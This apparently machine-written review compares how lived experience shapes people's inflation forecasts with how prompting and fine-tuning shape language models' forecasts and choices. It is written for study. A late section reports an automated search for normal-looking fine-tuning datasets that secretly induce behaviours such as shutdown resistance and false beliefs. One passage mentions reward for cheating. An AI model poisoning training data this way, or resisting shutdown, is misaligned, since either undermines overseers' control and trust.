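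These experiments mainly study how a model loses a habit. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced some of the language's rules, so the model had to learn new rules as well as drop old ones. It adjusted quickly at first, then took much longer to learn the new structure. Changing a forecast is probably more like this smaller experiment, since a model that learns to expect 8 percent inflation also has to stop expecting 2 percent.

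If the two speeds apply to forecasting, Gao and colleagues' correction to Qwen3-32B could be easier to undo than their results suggest. The training removed most of the model's overreaction in one-step-ahead forecasts, but perhaps not its cause, so a little further training on market commentary might bring the overreaction back. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and LoRA's small set of added weights may drift differently from the weights of a fully fine-tuned model.

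### Do people act on what they expect?

People can also recite a forecast they do not act on. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee receive the staff's inflation forecast and could repeat it, yet their votes leaned towards what they would expect from the inflation they had lived through. GPT-4o similarly summarised the research on short-term reversals, then ranked stocks as if recent winners would keep winning.

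People tend to act on their own stated forecasts. Money flowed into equity funds when surveyed investors were optimistic. Past experience is also correlated with what people do with their own money, including bond holdings, mortgages and household spending, and some of these effects last for decades.

Fine-tuned beliefs change behaviour less consistently. The SDF models used the wrong oven temperature in their code, but the documents about the gig economy didn't change behaviour on practical tasks. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), one belief that models learned about themselves made them 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong, while another had no clear effect on behaviour. Stating the belief in the prompt also shifted the choices of all ten models, so these effects don't generally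 depend on fine-tuning.

On this evidence, experience seems to affect people's choices more reliably than fine-tuning affects models' choices, but economists and AI researchers judge these effects by different standards. The 11-point effect of experienced bond returns on owning bonds is an average over thousands of people, and experience may have made no difference to many of them. Researchers who implant a belief in a model usually hope to see it in most of the model's answers, and they consider it a weakness if the belief collapses in even one kind of test. An implanted belief that changed one choice in ten would be a success by the economists' standard.

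Economists also have to separate changes in expectations from changes in willingness to take risks. Researchers who train a model, by contrast, know exactly which claim they implanted, but not how the model represents it.

Some of the gap between a model's words and its choices exists before any fine-tuning. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compared models' stated beliefs with their play in a trust game, in which one player gives money to another and hopes to get some back, and found that the two often disagreed. A model's forecasts can also conflict with each other. Suppose it gives a 60 percent chance that a stock will rise and a 45 percent chance that it won't. Someone could sell it two bets, one on each outcome, that pay $1 if they win. At 60 and 45 cents, the seller would collect $1.05 and pay out $1 whatever happened. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026)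 looked for such opportunities in GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 14 questions about a stock, on 100 combinations of stock and day. The contradictions were mostly small, with an average profit of 0.2 percent of the money staked and a profit of at least 1 percent in only 6 cases.

A mismatch after fine-tuning therefore means little unless researchers also measured it before fine-tuning. More capable models may start with less of a mismatch, since Smolin and Wilder could predict their decisions well from a single inferred belief. But none of these experiments used fine-tuning to give a model a new inflation forecast and then offered it a bet on the outcome. That test would be the closest equivalent to the evidence from households that had lived through high inflation and paid thousands of dollars extra for a fixed-rate mortgage.

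## Do models have anything like lived experience, as opposed to being told?

According to Malmendier and Nagel, people who lived through 1975 give that year's inflation rate more weight in their forecasts than people who know it only from records. A language model learns almost everything from text, so it seems to belong with the second group. Researchers have tried several possible substitutes for living through events: showing models a run of outcomes instead of telling them the odds, describing a personal past in the prompt, and training models on the results of their own actions.

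The line between lived experience and being told isn't perfectly sharp in people either. Stevanović mentions a laboratory study in which Salle and colleagues gave participants a simulated experience of past inflation. This "pseudo-lifetime experience" had a lasting effect on participants' beliefs, although none of them had paid the higher prices.

### Learning the odds from outcomes

Suppose a gamble wins 1 point 90 percent of the time and loses 10 points the rest of the time. Its average payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so it is slightly worse than a sure zero. People who read the odds of a gamble like this tend to choose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it is, while people who learn the odds by choosing repeatedly and seeing the results tend to choose as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

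Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 people play one of four such games for 100 rounds. After each round, players saw what both options had paid. They chose the gamble described above in 71 percent of rounds. In the mirror-image game, the gamble lost 1 point 90 percent of the time and won 10 otherwise. Its average payoff was slightly above zero, but people chose it in only 28 percent of rounds.

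People would behave like this if they relied on a few remembered rounds. Suppose a player recalls three past rounds at random and picks whichever option did better in them. The bad gamble looks good whenever none of the three contains the 10-point loss, which happens 73 percent of the time (0.9³). In the mirror-image game, the good gamble looks good only 27 percent of the time. These figures are very close to people's actual choices, but the same rule predicts 50 percent in another game, where people chose the better option 65 percent of the time.

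Players reacted least to a rare outcome three rounds after it happened, then more strongly again as more rounds passed, so the rounds they remembered were not simply the latest ones. Horowitz and Plonsky explain this by people's search for patterns, which leads them to act as if another rare outcome were becoming due.

### Why rare disasters still leave a mark

This seems to contradict *Depression Babies*. If experience leads people to neglect rare events, a single crash should not put them off shares for decades.

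Part of the answer is that the laboratory studies compare people's choices with the true odds, while the lifetime studies compare people with one another. Under the lifetime rule with λ = 1.5, a 50-year-old gives a single year from two decades ago about 2.4 percent of the total weight, hardly more than the 2 percent it would get if every year counted equally. A crash can therefore affect that person's forecasts without getting much more weight than its share of their life. Their forecasts differ from those of younger people because people born after the crash give it no weight. After a long calm, most people have never experienced a disaster, so they underestimate the danger, as people do in the laboratory, while the few who remember the last disaster do not.

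But this can't be the whole answer, because even players who had just suffered the rare loss usually chose the gamble again in the next round, 67 percent of the time compared with 78 percent after a win. Players who had chosen the sure zero, and so only saw the loss they had avoided, became more likely to try the gamble, at 58 percent compared with 48. A rare win also made people switch, so a surprise, good or bad, seems to make people more likely to change their last choice.

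The stakes were also tiny. Points affected the players' chance of winning a 50-pence bonus, whereas the Depression lasted for years and put many people out of work. Size, duration and emotion could each explain why losses in the Depression had a lasting effect and losses in the games did not, but Horowitz and Plonsky did not vary any of them.

### Reading a list of outcomes

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between pairs of gambles, presented in two ways. One version stated the odds, such as a 70 percent chance of $100. The other listed 20 or 100 payoffs that each gamble had supposedly produced. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

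The models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's, and changed only moderately when a list of payoffs replaced the odds. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5, and lists moved their choices much further from the agent's. But lists also made a large difference to most of the open reasoning models. The lists were far too short to strain the models' context, and many models chose better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

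People moved the other way, choosing more like the agent when they saw lists. Ge and colleagues also fitted a measure of how each group treats small probabilities, where 1 means no distortion and lower values mean overweighting. When lists replaced stated odds, the measure rose from 0.79 to 0.92 for people and from 0.81 to 0.99 for GPT-5.1, but fell from 0.82 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-Chat, a conversational model. So lists seem to have reduced the overweighting of rare outcomes in people and GPT-5.1 but increased it in DeepSeek-Chat. The exact values mean little, because a different version of the formula gave people a value of 0.13 for stated odds.

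Responding differently to the two forms isn't necessarily an error. Someone who sees 15 wins in 20 tries can't tell whether the true chance is 70 or 80 percent, while someone who reads the odds knows the chance exactly. Reading a list of outcomes is also a weak form of experience, since the reader didn't choose anything or wait for a result, so Ge and colleagues call their finding a description–history gap.

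### A hundred rounds with feedback

Horowitz and Plonsky gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash something closer to real experience by having them play the same games as their human participants. The models chose an option, learned what both had paid, and chose again. In one version the earlier rounds were part of the conversation, and in the other each prompt also included a full record of them. The table shows how often players chose the gamble or, in the last game, the better option. The final column is for an imaginary player that always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round.

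| Game | People | Models | Previous round's winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually wins 1, sometimes loses 10 | 71% | 74–90% | 90% |
| Usually loses 1, sometimes wins 10 | 28% | 14–49% | 10% |
| Pays 9 in half the rounds; the alternative pays 6 in the others | 65% | 50–61% | 50% |

On average, the models also neglected rare events, but through a different pattern of choices. Across all four games, 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices matched the previous round's winner, compared with 67 percent of people's. Under the adaptive rule, the models behaved like forecasters with a gain close to 1. They reacted strongly in the round after a 10-point loss, but the effect had almost vanished by the next round. Their response to rare outcomes did not return later, and they did not tend to abandon a winning option after a surprise. Even with the full record in the prompt, they mostly failed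 to use the averages, which would have been easy to calculate.

Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that models show no surprise because they have no expectations about outcomes and simply respond to prompts. Their experiment doesn't show this, because it recorded only choices. A model that expected each outcome to repeat would have played in much the same way. They could have distinguished the two possibilities by asking the models before each round how likely each outcome was.

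Both models are small and date from 2024. A current reasoning model might well calculate the averages, since such models closely followed expected payoffs in Ge and colleagues' study, though that study did not include repeated choices. But playing better would not give the model a person's long-term memory, because the game does not change its weights. The next conversation would start as if the hundred rounds had never taken place.

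### A career in one paragraph

A prompt can also give a model a past. In Stevanović's experiment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o forecast US inflation for 2021 in the role of an economist whose career either went back to the 1970s or began more recently. Stevanović ran each model five times per role with the data available at each of four dates in 2021. The table gives the average forecasts for three of the dates. Actual inflation for the year averaged 6.93 percent.

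| Data available in | Older economist | Younger economist | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 |
| April | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 |
| October | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 |

The gap in January was similar for Claude (1.56 points) and GPT-4o (1.35 points). When the prompt described no career, the forecast always fell between the other two. The long career therefore raised the forecast, and the recent one lowered it.

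The New York Fed's household survey shows a similar rise and fall. Before 2020, people over 60 expected about half a percentage point more inflation than people under 40. The gap grew to nearly 2 points by mid-2021 and had essentially disappeared by 2024. Stevanović argues that the gap closed because younger people had by then lived through an inflation surge of their own. The older group was also more confident, considering a narrower range of inflation rates likely.

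However, the size of the models' gap doesn't fit the theory behind the experiment. Stevanović assumes that each economist starts learning when their career begins. If someone started in 1972 and learned with the gain that Malmendier and Nagel estimated for households, the years up to 1982 would have only about 1 percent of the weight by 2021 and would raise the person's average by less than a tenth of a point. The mildly higher inflation of the 1980s and 1990s would add more, but the older economist's prompt emphasised the 1970s. In their explanations, the models mentioned that decade two to three times as often in the older role as in the younger one.

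So the models seem to have played a character for whom the 1970s were decisive. This fits how people usually describe experience, but not the estimated weights. Hindsight about 2021 may also have widened the gap. Stevanović presents the gap as a description, not a statistical test, because repeated runs of the same model are not independent.

### An age without a history

The Bank of England study is a useful contrast because its prompts gave each simulated person an age but no account of what that person had lived through. GPT-3.5-turbo had to supply that history itself, using any link between age and experience it had absorbed. The table compares how each age group in early 2023 perceived inflation over the past year with how people aged 16 to 24 perceived it. Anesti and colleagues held income, housing, social class, education and region constant for both the people and the model. The last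 column is based on official estimates of the inflation each group actually faced.

| Age | People | GPT-3.5-turbo | Official estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–34 | +1.47 | −0.99 | −0.12 |
| 35–44 | +2.53 | −0.87 | −0.28 |
| 45–54 | +3.96 | −0.80 | −0.46 |
| 55–64 | +5.02 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| 65–75 | +4.91 | +0.53 | −0.39 |

People aged 55 to 64 thought inflation was about 5 points higher than the youngest group did, although their own cost of living had risen slightly less. The model's estimates did not rise with age and were closer to the official figures. They followed the survey better on income and housing, so the description did affect its answers.

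Anesti and colleagues suggest that past inflation may have scarred the older respondents. That can explain only part of the pattern, because people aged 45 to 54 were also almost 4 points above the youngest group, and the oldest of them were about 11 in 1980. Many of them would remember the shorter bout of British inflation around 1990, but the survey can't show how much that mattered.

The contrast between people and the model is also much weaker for expectations than for perceptions. Asked about the coming year, people aged 55 to 64 answered only 1.56 points above the youngest group, and those aged 25 to 34 differed from it most. The model's difference for the 55-to-64 group was 0.22 points at its most predictable setting. It rose to 1.05 points when Anesti and colleagues allowed more randomness in the answers, but disappeared again for the oldest group.

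The two experiments suggest that giving a model a story about the past changes its answers, while giving it only an age does not. This evidence is only suggestive because the experiments used different models, countries and questions. A simple test would be to give a newer model a year of birth but no career and see whether its inflation forecasts change.

Other kinds of persona have worked better. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes work by Zarifhonarvar in which models assigned a political orientation reproduced the partisan bias in inflation expectations that surveys find. People write a great deal about how each party's supporters see the economy, and probably much less about which age groups overestimate inflation, which may be why models reproduce the partisan differences but not the age differences.

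*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Giving the models detailed personas brought no clear overall improvement in how well they matched the respondents' answers, and in many cases made the match significantly worse. Results for most questions hardly changed, while a few questions and some underrepresented groups accounted for much of the distortion.

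### Personal news and national news

Lived experience also matters because people pay more attention to what happens to them than to national statistics. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) tested whether models do the same when playing a 35-year-old who manages a household's finances. They told the models that the household had expected its income to grow by 3 percent. They then gave one piece of news about the household's income and one about national economic growth, each +5 or −5 percent, and asked for a new forecast of household income growth.

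To measure the influence of each piece of news, Wang and Liu adapted the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an old estimate with noisy new signals. A Kalman filter gives more weight to more reliable signals. Their behavioural version also lets one signal change the effect of the other:

new forecast = a × old forecast + b × personal news + c × national news + d × personal news × national news

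| Model | Weight on personal news (b) | Weight on national news (c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

When the personal news was good and the national news bad, GPT-4o forecast income growth of 2.38 percent on average. When the news was reversed, it forecast 1.25 percent. DeepSeek-V3 treated the two almost equally. When the models played a chief executive forecasting a company's profits, they gave more weight to national news than they had as a household, but also more to news about the company.

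The question was about the household's own income, and news of a pay rise is better evidence about that than news of national growth, so the preference for personal news that Wang and Liu call a human-like bias may be reasonable. Their example of rational behaviour, which they used to generate training data for another model, gives personal news a weight of 0.4 and national news 0.2. By that standard, GPT-4o reacted too strongly to both and gave personal news too little weight relative to national news.

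They also interpret a value of *a* below 1, such as GPT-4o's 0.48, as a sign that models discount their earlier beliefs. But the old forecast was 3 percent in every trial, so the regression can't separate its effect from a constant added to every answer.

A test closer to the human evidence would give a model both a household's grocery bills and the official inflation figure, then ask it about national inflation. The bills are the poorer guide, yet D'Acunto and colleagues found that people's expectations follow their own grocery bills. The model would still receive the bills as a line of text, just as it receives the official figure.

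### Documents and who wrote them

Everything so far happened in the context. An experience that lasts has to change the weights, and for a model that means training.

People who hear about an event second-hand usually care who told them. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the source matters when a model learns a false claim from generated documents. They had Claude rewrite the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to attribute it to believable invented ones, or to remove all such names. The three sets instilled the belief about equally well. A fourth set replaced technical language with everyday words, which weakened the belief somewhat on some tests, though the rewriting also made many documents more generic. Being consistent with the full account of the claim and stating it clearly mattered much more.

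Krasheninnikov and others had earlier suggested that models can learn during training to trust reliable-looking sources more. The two findings may be compatible. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, every source supported the same claim, so the model could not learn from them that some sources were right more often than others.

A person who reads in an anonymous pamphlet that prices will double can remember the claim and still doubt it. In these experiments, models trained on documents mostly didn't doubt the documents' claims in this way. Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that models use claims from training as ordinary knowledge, but usually say where a claim in the prompt came from. In this respect, a claim learned in training is more like something a person has found out for themselves than like hearsay. But nobody has shown that models also give such claims extra weight when forecasting,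 as people do with events they have lived through.

### Learning from its own actions

Slocum and colleagues also tried training on conversations instead of documents. In one, a user asks for reading on professional baking and the assistant recommends baking cakes at 450°F. Developers usually train a model only on the assistant's side of a conversation, which is the part it will have to produce. Training this way implanted the claims less well than documents did, while training on both sides worked about as well as documents. If a model learned more from what it said itself than from what it read, training on the assistant's side alone should have worked especially well.

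This is weak evidence about action because another model wrote the conversations, nothing depended on the answers, and leaving out the user's side also reduced the amount of text to learn from.

Reinforcement learning is more like acting, because the model learns from the scores of its own answers. Unlike a document, a score shows only how well an answer did, not what happened. The model also learns directly only about the answers it gives. If 1 percent of its answers forecast high inflation and it answers each question eight times, such a forecast will appear for only about 8 percent of the questions, so training can rarely reward it, even when it would have been right. Similarly, someone who sells all their shares after a crash can read about the recovery but does not profit from it.

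Jose and Stastny combined the two kinds of training, using documents that excused cheating and rewards for cheating. The documents did not stop the model from misbehaving in other ways too. This could mean that rewarded actions have more influence than documents, but the documents may have backfired, and the experiment measured what the model did, not what it predicted.

The forecasting models trained by Chandak and colleagues and in *AlphaBet* come closest to living through events, because they gave a probability and received a reward that depended on the outcome. But the researchers were interested in accuracy and did not train a comparison model on documents reporting the same outcomes, so their results can't show whether making the forecasts had any effect beyond that of learning what happened. None of these experiments measures whether acting changes a model's expectations more than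 reading does.

Researchers could test whether making forecasts affects a model differently from reading about them. They could have one model forecast inflation month by month through a surge and train it on its scores, then train a copy of the original model on a written record of those forecasts and outcomes, so that both had the same information. Before comparing the models' later forecasts, the researchers would have to check that both recalled the surge equally well, because otherwise a difference might only mean that one had learned more about it.

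## Does experience in one domain change expectations in another?

Research finds that remembering an illness or a spell of debt can raise a person's forecast of inflation. Similarly, a language model trained on cheerful restaurant reviews picks a risky stock more often than one trained on complaints. But Malmendier and Nagel found earlier that experience of stock returns had no significant effect on bond holdings, which suggests that experience affects only expectations about the same kind of thing.

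### How a question calls up memories

*The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) explains such spillovers with a theory of memory. When people forecast inflation, the question or whatever else is on their mind acts as a cue. They recall experiences that resemble the cue and use them to imagine the future.

probability of recalling an experience = (its similarity to the cue × how often it happened) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all experiences)

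Experiences therefore compete for recall, and a vivid personal memory can keep someone from thinking of what they know about past inflation. An experience's similarity to a cue depends on context (financial or medical, for example) and on emotion. In the simplest version of the theory, similarity is 1 if both match and falls by a fixed amount K for each mismatch.

Each experience a person recalls leads them to a forecast, and their answer is the average of those forecasts. A memory of high inflation leads directly to a forecast of high inflation. A memory of personal hardship does so by analogy, because the hardship was bad and most people think of high inflation as bad. The effect is weaker when the hardship has less to do with prices.

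Suppose someone's memory contains ten experiences: a spell of debt, a pay rise, an illness, a recovery and six ordinary days. The debt suggests 5 percent inflation, the pay rise 1 percent, the illness 4 percent, the recovery 2 percent and each ordinary day 3 percent. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind, the forecast is 3 percent. Then somebody mentions the debt. With K = 0.4, the debt has a similarity of 1, the pay rise and the illness 0.6 each, and the other experiences 0.2 each. Weighting the experiences by these similarities raises the forecast to 3.33 percent, although the person has learned nothing new about prices.

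Malmendier and Nagel's rule doesn't allow for this, because an event's weight depends only on its date and the person's age. The memory theory might also explain some overreaction to recent trends. A sharp rise in inflation resembles personal distress more than a small one does, so it may remind people of their own money troubles and push their forecasts too high. Bordalo and colleagues derive this effect from their equations, but their experiment doesn't test it.

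### Hardship and forecasts in a Dutch survey

In annual surveys of Dutch households from 2012 to 2022, people with more financial trouble expected higher inflation. People who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of financial trouble gave forecasts about half a percentage point higher, when the average forecast was about 3 percent. Households with more financial trouble may also differ from others in ways the surveys didn't measure, so Bordalo and colleagues ran an experiment in June 2024.

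Researchers divided 3,813 people at random into three groups. They asked one group whether they or a loved one had ever struggled financially, and another whether they or a loved one had had a serious illness or accident. Those who said yes (39 and 45 percent of the two groups) described the event, its difficulties and their emotions. The third group got neither question. Everyone then forecast inflation and national house prices for the next twelve months. The average forecasts were 5.46 percent for inflation and 6.51 percent for house prices. The table shows how much each reminder raised these forecasts, in percentage points.

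| Reminder | Inflation, whole group | Inflation, people with the hardship | House prices, whole group | House prices, people with the hardship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial hardship | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| Illness or accident | 0.29 | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The whole-group figures come from a fully randomized comparison, but only the effect of illness on house prices is significant at the 5 percent level. The larger figures are all significant, but they depend on who reported a hardship. The third group answered that question only after forecasting, which could bias the comparison. Similar shares reported hardships in all three groups, which makes a serious bias less likely. The question had no effect on people who had never had the hardship.

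The effect on a typical respondent was probably smaller than a full percentage point. The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations (about 0.14 for inflation) and converted them to percentage points using the spread of all the forecasts. The median inflation forecast was only 3 percent, but a minority of very high forecasts widened that spread.

Bordalo and colleagues had people rate how similar ten kinds of experience were to high inflation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Financial hardship scored between 4.5 and 5 on average, and illness just under 3. The combined effect of having had a hardship and being reminded of it was 0.30 standard deviations for financial hardship and 0.07 for illness, which fits the theory.

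But most of that difference came from the hardship itself. In the group without a reminder, people who had struggled financially expected inflation to be 1.27 points higher than others did, while past illness made no detectable difference. The two reminders had about the same effect on inflation forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues explain that money troubles may come to mind anyway when people think about prices, so a reminder adds less, whereas an illness may come to mind only when someone mentions it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a larger effect from either reminder would also have fitted it.

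Differences between individuals are better evidence that similarity matters. The reminder had more effect on people who considered their hardship more similar to high inflation. The relationship is weak, with forecasts 0.06 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of similarity. People rated similarity after forecasting, so giving a high forecast might have inclined them to give a high rating. The result held when the researchers used answers from a second survey in October to rule this out.

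The financial reminder also raised people's estimates of inflation over the past year by 1.8 points and made them about 10 percentage points more likely to explain their forecast with personal experiences or negative feelings. A gloomy mood alone could cause much of this, though it wouldn't explain why perceived similarity matters.

The reminders' effect had mostly faded by October, so a reminder is a poor model of the effect of lifetime experience, which can last for decades. But people still remember the hardship, and anything that brings it to mind can affect their forecasts again.

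### Irrelevant pictures and risky choices

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested the effect of reminders of past events on eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, in an investment game. Each model played 100 games of six rounds. In every round, it chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. In each game, the stock was either good, with a 75 percent chance of a gain in every round, or bad, with a 25 percent chance. Before each choice, the model saw a picture, such as a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described past events that the picture brought to mind. It was told that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. After learning the stock's result for the round, the model estimated the probability that the stock was good.

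Bayes' rule gives the correct probability:

1 ÷ (1 + 3^(losses − gains))

The probability p that the stock is good is 75 percent after one gain and 90 percent after two. The stock's average payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. To maximize its average payoff, a model should therefore choose the bond after one gain and the stock after two.

Zheng had volunteers rate how positive the pictures were, then sorted the pictures into ten groups. Each step up in positivity made the models 1.68 percentage points more likely to choose the stock. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get the paper's headline figure of 16.8 points. The most negative and most positive groups are only nine steps apart, so the difference between them is about 15 points. The probability the models stated rose by only 0.03 points per step and stayed close to the Bayesian answer.

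A model that thought the stock had a 60 percent chance of being good was more likely to buy it after a happy picture than after a sad one, even though its expectation was the same in both cases. A greater willingness to take risks would produce the same pattern, so Zheng's main result is evidence about choices more than about expectations. In the Dutch experiment, by contrast, the forecasts changed.

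The design may have hidden some effect on expectations. The models stated their probabilities only after choosing and seeing the payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, it rose by 0.38 points with each step from the most negative group to the most positive, or about 3.4 points in total. The models had also been told that there was a correct answer and that an accurate estimate would earn a bonus, whereas the Dutch respondents had no formula for next year's inflation. Showing a model the same pictures and asking it for an inflation forecast would be a closer comparison.

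Zheng interprets the results as a form of memory retrieval. Across runs with the same picture, the models chose the stock more often when they had described more positive events. But a model's "recollection" is text it has just written, which was still in its context when it chose, so the models may have reacted to the cheerful words without retrieving anything like a memory. The pictures had less effect on the GPT-5 models, whose choices were also closer to what their stated probabilities implied.

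### Restaurant reviews and the stock market

A picture in the context is like the Dutch reminders, while fine-tuning is more like the hardship itself, because its effect stays in the weights. Zheng fine-tuned four copies of GPT-4o-mini, each on its own set of about 4,000 to 5,300 invented texts. Two sets were financial news and two were restaurant reviews, with one all-positive and one all-negative set of each kind. The models then played the same game, with short texts in place of pictures. The table shows how often they chose the stock.

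| Training text | Positive | Negative | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial news | 59% | 34% | 25 points |
| Restaurant reviews | 51% | 42% | 9 points |

Text about finance had the larger effect on a financial choice, as a theory based on similarity would predict. But two kinds of text are too few to establish a gradient, and news stories differ from restaurant reviews in style and emotional tone as well as in subject. Zheng also did not train a copy on neutral text, which matters because such training can itself change choices. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, training three models on neutral reactions moved their choices towards one positive belief, that of being worthy, by 14 to 24 percentage points.

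Positive texts shown during the game increased how often models chose the stock, and the increase was larger for models trained on positive text. This resembles the Dutch finding that a reminder affected only people who had lived through the hardship.

Fine-tuning also changed how the models gambled when the prompt gave the odds. In one task they could bet any part of a sum, with a 67 percent chance of losing the bet and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times as much. The models trained on positive text bet more, even when that text was about restaurants. Since the odds were given, this looks like a change in willingness to take risks. In response to a question about attitude to risk, 92 of 100 answers from the model trained on positive reviews described it as risk-loving, compared with 23 from the model trained on negative reviews.

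Some results do concern expectations. Zheng reports that the positive restaurant reviews also raised the stated probability that the stock was good. In another test, the models judged whether real headlines from 2024 were good or bad for a company's short-term stock price. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average answer was 0.20 for the model trained on positive financial news and −0.41 for the one trained on negative news. These judgments are close to forecasts, but thousands of positive stories may also have made the first model more inclined to give favourable answers regardless of what it expected.

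### Datasets with unexpected side effects

One might guess that cheerful text would make a model bolder, but other side effects of training are much harder to foresee. In an earlier experiment cited in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), training on outdated bird names led a model to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like this, so Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues automated the search for more.

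They start with a target behaviour, such as becoming distressed when criticised, and look for sets of about 150 questions and answers that meet three conditions:

- Fine-tuning a model on them makes the behaviour more common.
- They look like ordinary training data.
- Someone who reads them would not expect the effect.

One of the four search methods is evolutionary. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another model generates the data. The method then fine-tunes a small model on each dataset and scores the results. It keeps the best descriptions, makes small changes to them and repeats the process for 40 generations. A second method trains a model to rewrite the answers in existing data. The other two use a model told to adopt the behaviour, either to write new answers or to select existing ones, and discard anything that would reveal the behaviour. The four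 methods produced 9,119 candidates, of which 6,575 passed a second round of scoring by a different model.

Few of these datasets change what a model assumes about the world. Only one of the eight target behaviours, acting as if in the nineteenth century, involves a factual assumption. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues give dataset counts only for the most and least common behaviours, so the nineteenth-century behaviour accounts for between 8 and 19 percent of the collection. A later release covers 18 behaviours, none of which is an economic forecast. It adds belief in a flat Earth and denial of human-caused climate change.

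Even the nineteenth-century datasets may only train a model to play a role, and their effect was often weak. The datasets that the evolutionary search found for this behaviour scored at most 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers also tested how well people and models could predict the effects. They showed 21 machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task.

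| Correct if the answer was | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |

Scores are higher in the second row because most datasets had several effects. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the target, it usually answered that the model would resist being shut down, and 67 percent of the datasets did have that effect. The effects were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on 540 datasets from the later release, only 66 percent met the same standard for their target behaviour.

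These figures suggest that a dataset's apparent subject can be a poor guide to what fine-tuning on it will change. They don't show how predictable ordinary fine-tuning is, because the search was designed to favour datasets whose effects are hard to predict.

### Similarity in memory and in a network

People's own similarity ratings helped to predict which hardships affected their forecasts. In a network, what matters is whether two examples move the weights in the same direction. For one small step of plain gradient descent on example A, the change in the error on example B is roughly

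−learning rate × (slopes for A · slopes for B)

Each slope is the rate at which an example's error changes as one weight changes, and the dot means multiplying the matching slopes and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights, with slopes of 3 and 4 for A and 4 and 3 for B. The sum is 24, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on A lowers the error on B by about 0.24. If a third example has slopes of 4 and −3, its sum with A is zero, so a step on A leaves the third example's error almost unchanged.

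Two texts that seem similar to a reader may have little effect on each other in training. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts in Llama 2 7B and found that similarity in meaning poorly predicted similarity in slopes. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), the alignment of slopes between datasets depended more on the format of the answers than on the task. Datasets with the same answer format, such as a single letter, had closely aligned slopes, while those with different formats had almost no alignment. Training on multiple-choice questions about inflation might thus affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about biology more than its essays about inflation.

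The memory theory has no counterpart to this, because similarity in that theory depends on context and emotion. However, the slopes describe how one small step affects prediction errors and may not predict how a forecast changes after long fine-tuning. The effect of the restaurant reviews suggests that emotional tone can carry over from one subject to another in models too.

To compare the two kinds of similarity directly, researchers could use the ten experiences in the Dutch survey, which include divorce, job loss and extreme weather. For each experience, they could write a set of first-person accounts that never mention prices, keeping length, format and emotional tone the same across sets. They would fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each set, and another on neutral accounts, then measure each copy's inflation forecast in several ways.

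If models follow the same gradient as people, accounts of financial hardship should raise the forecast most and accounts of illness much less. If every hardship raised it equally, emotional tone alone would explain the effect. The order might instead follow the alignment of the slopes rather than people's ratings, which would mean that models judge similarity differently from people. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* uses a statistical version of this approach to test whether changes follow the emotional tone of the trained belief, its subject or the specific belief.

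With only ten experiences, the rank correlation between people's ratings and the effects on the model would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Researchers would need more kinds of experience, and several training runs for each because the side effects often failed to reappear.

Researchers should also ask the models to forecast something else, such as hospital waiting times, for which the accounts of illness should matter more than those of debt. A model that had only become more pessimistic in general would predict both higher inflation and longer waits, whichever hardship it had trained on.

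## What else could explain the findings, and what test would separate the explanations?

Models trained on text in date order favour the latest facts, GPT-4o predicts that last week's winning stocks will keep winning, and training on cheerful reviews makes a model buy a risky stock more often. These findings resemble the effects of experience on people, but they may have other causes. A model might imitate people who extrapolate, reflect how often something appears in its training data, update roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, or answer as a character who holds a certain belief.

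### Four rivals to experience

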